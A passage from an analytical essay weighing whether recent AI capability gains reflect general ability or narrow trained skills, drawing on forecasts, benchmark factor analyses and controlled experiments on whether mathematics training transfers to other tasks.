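Ruthenis also suspects that users supply much of the intelligence they see. In brainstorming, a model produces many ideas and the user picks out the sensible one. Ruthenis thinks this choice is the essential part, even though it takes little effort, and that models left alone choose the good idea no more often than chance. He applies this to a reported case of AI making a scientific discovery, in which the scientists had chosen a problem they knew had an answer within reach, and then picked the correct hypothesis from the model's list. Because this objection is about judgement, it can't be refuted by showing that a model solves problems other people have set.

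Like Patel, Ruthenis counts the developers' own efforts as evidence. He argues that if language models had even the beginnings of general ability, then even AutoGPT, a crude agent program from early 2023, would have brought it out. That argument is too strong, because a capable model may still need a better harness, just as a capable person needs a notebook. ARC Prize found that Astra's score depended heavily on how the harness handled its memory.

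The overall view is hard to test because it can fit almost any result. Outsiders can't see the training data, so a defender can always say that a solved problem must have been close to something in it. One commenter on the essay complained that the results Ruthenis would accept as proof amounted to general intelligence itself, with no intermediate steps. Another defended Ruthenis, noting that researchers had repeatedly been wrong to think a task would require general intelligence, as Douglas Hofstadter was about chess.

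Ruthenis did make forecasts, however. In a comment beneath *A Bear Case*, apparently his own, he put about 80% on the overall picture. He expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that were reliable in fixed settings but failed badly outside them, and he did not expect it to spread meaningfully beyond fields where checking is easy. He also wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident, and that GPT-6 would bring subtle conveniences and meaningless jumps in benchmark scores. This part of his forecast has held up poorly. Astra, a GPT-6 model, worked out unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, and ARC Prize called it a noticeable step change, although Ruthenis had been imagining models that improved mainly through far larger pretraining runs.

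Progress in mathematics is weaker evidence against his view. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and said it wasn't that difficult. He thought that mathematics being "solved" might invalidate the rest of his predictions, but high scores on set problems fall short of that, because mathematicians also choose conjectures and build theories. Success in games that the computer scores doesn't contradict his central forecast, which is that the gains will stop where results stop being easy to check.

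### Sutskever, Karpathy and LeCun

Three well-known AI researchers have taken positions close to these. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second to have the better career, and said current models are like a more extreme version of the first. His explanation partly matches Leech's, since he thought companies choose their training environments with benchmarks in mind.

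Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote in the same month that the best predictor of whether AI will automate a task is whether the task can be verified. Conventional software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks can also master tasks that can be retried endlessly and scored automatically. He argued that this is why models improve quickly in mathematics and code but lag in work that depends on context or common sense. Games with a definite way of winning are verifiable, so Astra's success fits Karpathy's view better than Sutskever's.

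Both men spoke before the results of 2026, so their remarks can't be read as judgments of those results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence. He argues that predicting text doesn't give a system the model of the physical world that it would need for planning. Because he objects to the systems' design, he would expect this weakness to remain however much they are trained on checkable problems. Laboratory work would test that claim, but puzzles on a small grid hardly do.

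### What should happen if the gains are narrow

If the gains are narrow, progress should closely follow developers' training effort. A model should do well on a task it was trained on, but much worse after a change that wouldn't trouble a person, such as a new file format or a different way of recording the same measurements. Each new field should need about as much training material as the last, even for models that have already mastered many fields. Successive models should also improve much more slowly on tasks that can't be scored automatically than they do at mathematics.

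Patel's macrophage problem would make a good test. A technician could spend an afternoon correcting a model's mistakes on slides from a laboratory whose methods are not in the model's training data. If the gains are narrow, the model should still make many of the same mistakes the next morning, though a new human colleague would have stopped making them well before then.

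## The case that breadth can be bought task by task

Even if practice on one kind of task does little for a model's performance on others, AI could still come to do most useful work if developers trained it on enough kinds of task. Steve Newman, a software engineer who now heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, has asked how far a developer could get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", and called this one of the trillion-dollar questions.

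Greg Burnham of Epoch AI doubts there is any limit in principle. Large developers have the money, and their models can absorb many kinds of training data, so with the right data and enough compute they can keep raising scores on every benchmark at once. But if the contingent explanation is right and abilities are separate, developers must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Burnham therefore expects AI to keep improving quite generally, but only while growth and investment continue to fund it. A funding crisis would then slow progress in every field at once.

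Some people who take this position think covering many tasks in training is enough by itself. Others expect that with enough variety, models will begin to do well on tasks nobody trained them for, as language models did when developers moved to broader collections of text.

### Enough data for every job

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview with Patel that current algorithms could automate white-collar work even if algorithmic progress stalled, provided developers had enough of the right kinds of data (quoted in Pathless Path's *Why is everyone in AI talking about the end of work?*). He thought automating this work would cost a trivial amount compared with the salaries paid for it. A developer can train one model and run any number of copies, whereas a company has to train each new accountant.

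Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, had said something similar in 2023. She expected that systems able to speed up AI research enormously would still be much worse at transferring skills than the human brain, which evolved on the savannah but can run a company. She thought this would be fine because developers would have trained the systems on exactly the work they wanted done. Newman, commenting online as snewman, replied that it wasn't obvious how anyone would train a model to do high-level software engineering. He had won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad while at school, and by then had been programming for almost ten years, but he wouldn't have been much use to an engineering team. He didn't know how to plan a project, organise a large program or work out what a badly written requirements document meant, and these skills are hard to turn into exercises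 with an answer key.

Newman also thought that models lacked the long-term memory and the habit of exploring and revising that a week-long project requires, and he saw no large store of data from which they could learn either. Reinforcement learning has since taught models some of that habit, at least on checkable problems, as R1-Zero's backtracking showed. This is a point in favour of coverage, because developers got around a shortage of data that had looked like a serious obstacle. Newman still listed memory as a possible gap in August 2025, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, although he admitted that he didn't really know what was missing.

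Automating most of a job may also be worth less than it sounds. *You Better Mechanize*, an essay on automating work, argues that automating 50% or even 90% of a job leaves the human as the bottleneck, and that much of the value lies in the long tail of remaining tasks. If AI instantly does 90 hours of a 100-hour project, a person has to do the other ten. That is a tenfold gain, but the firm still needs the person, and the last ten hours probably include the tasks that are hardest to turn into training data.

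### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning

The other version of the view starts from the history of language models. Before 2020, developers usually trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat carefully fine-tuned models. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argue that reinforcement learning is still at the stage before GPT-3. They agree with the sceptics that the resulting skills generalise poorly and break down outside the training settings. But they attribute this to the small number of settings, and expect that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

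Barnett and his colleagues base their argument on how little human work R1's training problems represent compared with GPT-3's training text. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need roughly six years of continuous work to solve them. Writing the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training text would take tens of thousands of years. Reinforcement learning for R1 used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Barnett and his colleagues consider a run with a thousand times as many, comparable to what leading developers use for pretraining. If the model practiced each problem as much as R1 did, the run would need tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years to complete. They put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years, about the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game Grand Theft Auto V.

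Nobody can write that many exercises by hand, so the proposal is "replication training", in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. A computer can compare the two programs, and there is plenty of software to copy. The model would have to read carefully, recover from mistakes and work steadily on tasks that take people months.

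These habits would also be useful in science, but all the exercises are in software. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would lead to full automation, because a model could become a sophisticated programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside narrow software domains. Their proposal is therefore better at supplying a large quantity of practice than the variety their argument depends on. They also have a commercial interest, since their company, Mechanize, builds reinforcement learning environments.

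Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the same comparison from his own experience in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web. Amodei recalled giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough linear regression that it had never seen in exactly that form. He thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way, from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He said that Anthropic builds environments to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. This responds directly to Patel's argument that buying so many environments shows a lack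 of faith in generalisation.

Amodei saw GPT-2's development firsthand, so his account of the precedent deserves weight, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. Eight months after the Mechanize essay, he still expected most of the generalisation to come later. He said Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't, but he gave no measurements, and controlled tests of transfer would be better evidence. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is the kind of result Barnett and his colleagues predicted, provided it hadn't practised on many similar games.

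Another weakness of the comparison with pretraining is that a model can learn from every token of text, whereas an attempt at a task may only be marked right or wrong at the end. Newman estimates that this provides roughly one bit of learning per attempt. People had also already written the text for their own reasons, but someone has to build and test each environment.

Returns to training may also diminish. Amodei said that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of training time, so if ten times the training adds ten points, the next ten points need a hundred times the original amount. Patel cites a much less favorable estimate that Toby Ord pieced together from OpenAI's published charts. Ord suggested that a gain like the one between GPT generations would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which is a thousand times the increase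 Barnett and his colleagues discuss. However, Ord's estimate comes from models trained on a fairly narrow range of problems, and Barnett and his colleagues expect variety to help as well as compute.

### What 10,000 kinds of task would cost

The total cost depends heavily on how much transfer there is. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that useful work consists of 10,000 kinds of task and that an environment for each costs $1 million. Suppose also that each environment helps with k other kinds of task, enough that they don't need their own.

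If k is 0, the developer needs 10,000 environments. If k is 5, each environment covers six tasks, so 1,667 environments could be enough, but only if no two cover the same task. If the extra tasks each environment covers are random, some will already be covered. A developer who always builds the next environment for an uncovered task then needs about (10,000 / k) × ln(k + 1) environments, where ln is the natural logarithm.

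| Other kinds of task each environment helps (k) | Environments and cost with no overlap | Environments and cost with random overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000, or $10 billion | 10,000, or $10 billion |
| 5 | 1,667, or $1.7 billion | about 3,600, or $3.6 billion |
| 50 | 197, or $0.2 billion | about 790, or $0.8 billion |

Even with no transfer, companies this large could afford the $10 billion, so coverage alone is a serious possibility. Transfer makes the work much cheaper but helps least at the end. With k at 50 and random overlap, the first 9,000 kinds of task take about 430 environments and the last 1,000 take another 360, because by then each new environment mostly helps with tasks that are already covered. In practice, the last tasks left would probably be those that resemble no others, so the end could cost even more.

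The two versions of the view differ on what happens to k as a developer builds more environments. If gains come from coverage alone, k stays low, and the thousandth field costs about as much as the tenth. If variety brings transfer, k rises, and each new field costs less than the last. Developers could check this in their own records, but they don't publish them.

The estimate also depends heavily on the figure of 10,000 kinds of task. Patel's example of recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides suggests that many tasks are specific to one laboratory. If 10,000 laboratories had 100 such tasks each, there would be a million kinds to cover. At the same price, covering them would cost $1 trillion with no transfer, and about $20 billion even with k at 50 and no overlap.

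One way to avoid this expense is to have the models collect the training data at work. Patel describes Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model. Second Thoughts considers a similar plan, in which developers apprentice AIs to every job and combine the results, but Newman isn't sure it would work. Training as an accountant may change a network in ways that don't combine well with the changes from training as a therapist. An AI accountant will also have learned clients' secrets, which the developer must keep out of the shared model. K2-Horizon's merged experts show that combining models can work on a small scale, with some further training afterwards. The larger difficulty is that an apprentice has to be able to learn on the job, an ability Patel finds missing.

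### Research, where the task is new

Research is the hardest case for this view, because the result a scientist is looking for is by definition not yet in the data. Amodei put 90% on AI reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. If AI did fall short, he thought, it would be because many, but not all, of the gains from mastering everything verifiable had carried over to such tasks.

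The usual reply is that new results are often new combinations of known methods. There are about 166 million ways to choose three methods from 1,000, and researchers can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. A model that knows all 1,000 could produce something new while using only a known method at each step. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, concedes much of this. He says that models are good at combining remembered things in interesting ways, but that they can't go beyond their training data, as his own research and development work constantly requires him to do. He also admits that the data is so vast, and can be combined in so many ways, that nobody really knows yet how much this limits them.

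Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, extends the reply to work that nobody can check as a whole. He argues that much of this work consists of parts that someone can check, and that training on those parts and their combinations can cover more than people might think. He adds that trained skills often work outside the training distribution, though less well. In gene editing, for example, a laboratory can test whether a guide molecule leads to a cut at the intended place in the DNA, and a developer could build practice tasks around that test. But somebody first had to see that a bacterial defence system might be useful for editing genes, and no set of practice tasks would have included that question.

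Newman doubts that large projects divide so neatly. Each part of a software project he finishes helps him understand the problem slightly better, and after twenty parts he may rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, that understanding doesn't accumulate. Training on whole projects would avoid this, but it would be very slow. If each of R1-Zero's five million or so attempts had been a month-long project, they would have added up to more than 400,000 years of work. Agents could do computational projects faster and many at a time, but a physical experiment such as a month-long cell culture would take just as long.

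The combination argument is therefore strongest where each combination takes little time or money to try, as is often the case in mathematics and software, because a model can then make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas. Newman saw something similar in August 2025, when models tended to solve FrontierMath problems by recalling an obscure theorem or working through a long calculation. He noted that much of a proof's value lies in the insight a mathematician gains from finding it, and wondered how much human work needs that kind of insight. In a laboratory that can run only ten experiments a year, a model with 166 million possible combinations would need good judgement to choose which few to test.

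## Whether one ability lies behind benchmark scores

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, which could mean that one underlying ability is improving or that many abilities are improving at once. Psychologists have argued over the same pattern in humans since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers now apply the statistical methods from that debate to AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

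### From a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model on any benchmark.

The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. It is close to 1 if the models' scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together, 0 if scores on one do not help predict scores on the other, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

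A principal component is a weighted sum of each model's standardised scores. For the first component, the analyst picks the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible from one model to the next. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit.) If the benchmarks mostly agree about which models are good, the weights all come out positive and the sum works as an overall score. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on, until there are as many components as benchmarks. If λ₁ is the variance of the first component, λ₂ that of the second and so on, the first component's share of the total is

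λ₁ / Σλ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K),

where K is the number of benchmarks. With standardised scores, the λs add up to K.

For example, if two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, then λ₁ is 1.8 and λ₂ is 0.2, so the first component's share is 90%. If the correlation is 0, both λs are 1 and the share is 50%, the lowest it can be with two benchmarks. When every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, although chance correlations raise the share when there are few models.

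A large share means that one number per model reproduces most of the table. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that, in psychology, a general factor that summarises test scores is different from a general ability that causes them. Principal components can provide the summary, but other evidence is needed to find the cause.

### Epoch's general component and "Claudiness"

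Epoch AI ran this analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were similar in size, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Science, coding and mathematics therefore all count towards the same overall score.

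Epoch filled the many empty cells in its table with estimates based on the five nearest neighbours in the data. This may have made the common pattern look stronger than it is, because estimates based on similar cases are unlikely to depart from that pattern.

The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights to video understanding, a visual puzzle test and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

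A model with a high Claudiness score is worse at mathematics than its overall score would suggest, though not necessarily bad at it. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The five most "Claude-y" models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may have a different profile.

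In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models that took them. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as on one in the same category.

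### One number for every model

Epoch uses this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Their equation is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With α_b at 1, it scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

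Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible scores, but the method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The remaining errors suggested some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

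The equation treats a model's capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues admit that it isn't one and say they made this assumption for simplicity. The good fit shows that the simplification works for ranking models on the benchmarks people use, but not that models have one ability.

Index points are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing comes from a statistical convention. On Epoch's curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently. Benchmark designers also choose tests that separate current models, so the set of benchmarks changes as the models do. A steady rise in the index is therefore good evidence that newer models outrank older ones, but weak evidence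 about how much any underlying ability has grown.

### Two worlds with the same correlations

Release dates complicate all of these figures. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover many years will seem to agree. METR's time horizon scores, for instance, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, two models that nearly any test would rank in the same order.

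To see how misleading this can be, suppose developers release four models a year for three years, and every model takes a mathematics test and a biology test.

In one world, each model has a single ability that determines both its mathematics and biology scores, give or take four points of luck. In 2023, two models have an ability of 32 and two have an ability of 8. In the other world, mathematics and biology are separate abilities. Each model is five points above or below that year's average in each subject, and being good at one is unrelated to being good at the other.

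| Model released in 2023 | One ability: mathematics, biology | Separate abilities: mathematics, biology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 28 | 25, 25 |
| B | 28, 36 | 25, 15 |
| C | 12, 4 | 15, 25 |
| D | 4, 12 | 15, 15 |

Progress is equally fast in both worlds. The four 2024 models score 30 points more than these, and the four 2025 models score 60 points more.

Across all twelve models, the correlation between mathematics and biology is 0.96 in both worlds, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance in both, so no one could tell the worlds apart from these figures alone. In the world of separate abilities, the scores are correlated only because developers improve models in both subjects every year.

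Within a single year, the correlation is 0.8 in the world with one ability and 0 in the world with two. When models have the same date, skill in mathematics predicts skill in biology only if something other than the date connects the two skills.

### What remains when release date is removed

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, made this kind of comparison with real models. He collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, coding and hard science questions. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

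Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. The formula above gives the same figure for five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.71. The share was also 77% for seven models released between April and September 2024. When he randomly shuffled the scores in a table of that size, the share exceeded 58% only one time in twenty.

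Compared with other models released around the same time, a model that was unusually good at mathematics was usually also good at science questions and coding. Release date therefore does not fully explain the correlation between scores on these benchmarks. This is the strongest statistical evidence for a general ability, although it comes from few models and mostly from exam-style tests.

Krakauer reports a decline in the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% once reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 arrived. He thinks developers had all relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. If he is right, this would support the view that reinforcement learning builds separate skills.

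But the 64% comes from only four models. Random numbers for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so we can infer almost nothing from the figure. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to test, and in the groups large enough to test, no second component was larger than chance could explain. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is also based on few models, eight for the first figure and seven for the second. Easy benchmarks could also have caused it, because when most models score near the top, the remaining differences are largely luck.

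Krakauer also argues that models trade off some abilities against others. After he removed the first component, which reflects each model's overall level, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from the arithmetic, because removing the overall level means that a model that looks strong on some tests has to look weak on others. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the average has to be close to −0.25 even if no trade-off exists. The individual pairs are more informative, because contest mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with coding. Models may therefore differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall level.

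A much larger sample shows a similar general factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They used a related method, factor analysis, which separates what tests share from what is specific to each. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in studies of people. Half of the models in their larger sample were less than about five months old, so there was far less time than in Epoch's data for scores to rise together because newer models were better.

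The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, none involved pictures, and many came from the same benchmark, MMLU, so some agreement between scores was likely.

Ilić and Gignac also doubt that the factor should be called intelligence. It may measure achievement, meaning skill acquired from material like the test. Gignac had argued elsewhere that language models show more evidence of achievement than of intelligence, because a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the system. In the 2024 study, they leave the question open and call the factor "artificial general ability". Finding a common factor can't settle the question, because broad enough training could also raise every score.

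### Larger models do better at everything

Comparing models of the same date doesn't rule out that developers with more money improved many separate skills at once, because those models still differ in size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of weights in a model. Larger models usually also take more computing power and data to train, so they cost more to develop.

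In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from ability, using 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions on tasks such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and tracking items as they are swapped. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but far from all of it.

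Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI model's size affects several abilities, which in turn affect its scores. An ordinary factor analysis had produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the new model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. One was strongest on simple tasks such as counting, and the other on tasks that seem to need reasoning or a feel for language. A smaller factor, which accounted for 14%, was strongest on tasks that require keeping track of many steps, and appeared mostly in the largest AI models.

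Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size, but another result in the thesis weakens this conclusion. The new model also uses an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line. When Kearns made only that change and left size out, the largest factors had 41% and 37%, almost the same split. The single factor therefore seems to have broken up mostly because of the curve, not size. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

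The factor could be real even if model size explained all of it. Larger models might do better at everything because size improves one general ability, or because it gives them room for more separate skills. Size also can't explain what reinforcement learning does to a given model, because the training adjusts existing weights without adding any.

### Adding people to the scale

The single scale works much less well when it includes people. Most people can solve almost all of the original ARC puzzles, but those without scientific training score near chance on GPQA. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on those puzzles, so no single score can rank both groups correctly on both tests.

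In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to four axes and added groups of people to compare with the models. The axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models were ahead of every human group on the science axis, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. These estimates are very uncertain because only 6% of the score table was filled in and the researchers had to make assumptions about how the human groups rank. They also came just before GPT-6 Astra's release.

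The lead in science also depends on what the tests measure. A capable person who knows nothing about the subject can score below chance on GPQA, so a model that recalls facts from every field has a large advantage. That advantage has little to do with planning or interpreting an experiment.

Judging by the four axes, part of the agreement among models seems to come from comparing them only with each other. Models learn from much the same text by similar methods, so they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. If all of them are better at recalling science than at solving puzzles, that gap hardly affects the correlations between benchmarks and becomes obvious only when people take the same tests.

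### Why Mitchell and Epoch can both be right

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell writes that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans, but not in AI. This seems to contradict all of the correlations above, including Epoch's finding that success on one benchmark predicts success on others quite well.

Mitchell asks whether a single model's success on one task shows that it can do a similar task, whereas Epoch's correlations measure whether many models rank in the same order on different tasks.

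One of her examples is a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems.

In an invented example, three models score 95%, 90% and 80% on ordinary problems, and 60%, 50% and 35% on the versions with extra details. The ranking is identical and the correlation is above 0.99, but every model loses at least 35 points on problems that most people would find equally easy. The drop doesn't lower the correlation, because calculating a correlation subtracts each test's average from its scores.

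Averaging over many questions also hides a model's inconsistency. A model can fail unpredictably on individual problems and still have a stable average across a thousand. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the average correlation among all 12 tests was 0.73, but it was 0.63 among the six shortest, which had no more than about 50 questions each. The difference may arise because longer tests average out more noise, although the short tests also covered different subjects.

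Epoch's result helps a laboratory choose between two models, since the one that leads on most benchmarks is a sensible first choice. Mitchell's warning matters more if the laboratory wants to know whether it can trust that model to interpret its data. Newer models may be less easily distracted than the mostly older ones in her examples, but a high correlation between benchmarks can't show whether they are.

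### A test that developers didn't prepare for

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores agree with the general component. This is hard because most training data is undisclosed, so outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual benchmarks that become well known may give a distorted picture.

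A laboratory could avoid some of this by writing questions from unpublished records of its failed experiments and giving them to models of similar size released within a few months of each other. If the models that lead on mathematics and code also led on this test, a general ability would become more plausible. If the ranking bore little relation to the one on mathematics and code, separate skills would be the better explanation, provided the test had enough questions to rule out luck. The laboratory would also need to check the scores as well as the ranking, because a model could come first and still misinterpret most of the experiments.

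## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other reasoning

Developers train their models on many subjects at once, so correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether training in one subject improves performance in another. Researchers can test this in a controlled experiment by training a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then giving the original and the copy the same tests in other subjects. Several groups have done this since 2025 with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their results differ, partly because they started from different models and tested different subjects.

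### Mathematics practice by two methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation. For most models that had become good at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning consistently gave better results outside mathematics than supervised fine-tuning, which often made models worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

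These models also differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights and no previous reasoning training, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by a larger model, keeping only solutions with the right answer. The scores below are percentages.

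| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions exactly) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

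Both methods greatly improved the model's performance on contest mathematics and helped with science questions. But imitation made the model worse at programming and medical questions, and much worse at following instructions and spotting invented statements. Reinforcement learning improved all six scores, although the score for following instructions rose by less than a point.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain,

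relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before,

and average it over a group of tests. The index for a group is then

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

A positive index means the other skills improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means they got worse. After reinforcement learning, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, an average of 1.76. On the four tests that need little reasoning, they were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, an average of 0.52. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, which is 29.3 when calculated from unrounded figures. The copy that imitated solutions had an index of −41.2.

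The index of 29.3 overstates how evenly the gains spread. Relative gains are largest where the starting score is low, and the relative gain of 1.82 comes from a single reading test, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6. The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks. Its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, but its gain in mathematics, which the index divides by, was tiny. The index is therefore more useful for showing whether other skills survive mathematics training than for measuring how much they improve.

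The damage from imitation seems to come from training on another model's text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to produce, so small changes to its weights are enough. In imitation, it learns the other model's phrasing along with its solutions. To measure this, Huan and colleagues had each trained copy write an answer, then checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token. When they asked for a resignation email, the ranking changed for 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and for 158 after imitation. The 158 included many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in an email.

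The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the explanation accordingly. It attributes transfer to training the model on its own output (on-policy training), whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. So a developer could fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions and keep much of the benefit.

### Law, finance and medicine

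Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at subjects further from mathematics. They call mathematics and code structured because solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. They class law, finance and medicine as unstructured because answering a question may involve reading a long document, judging conflicting evidence or coping with missing information.

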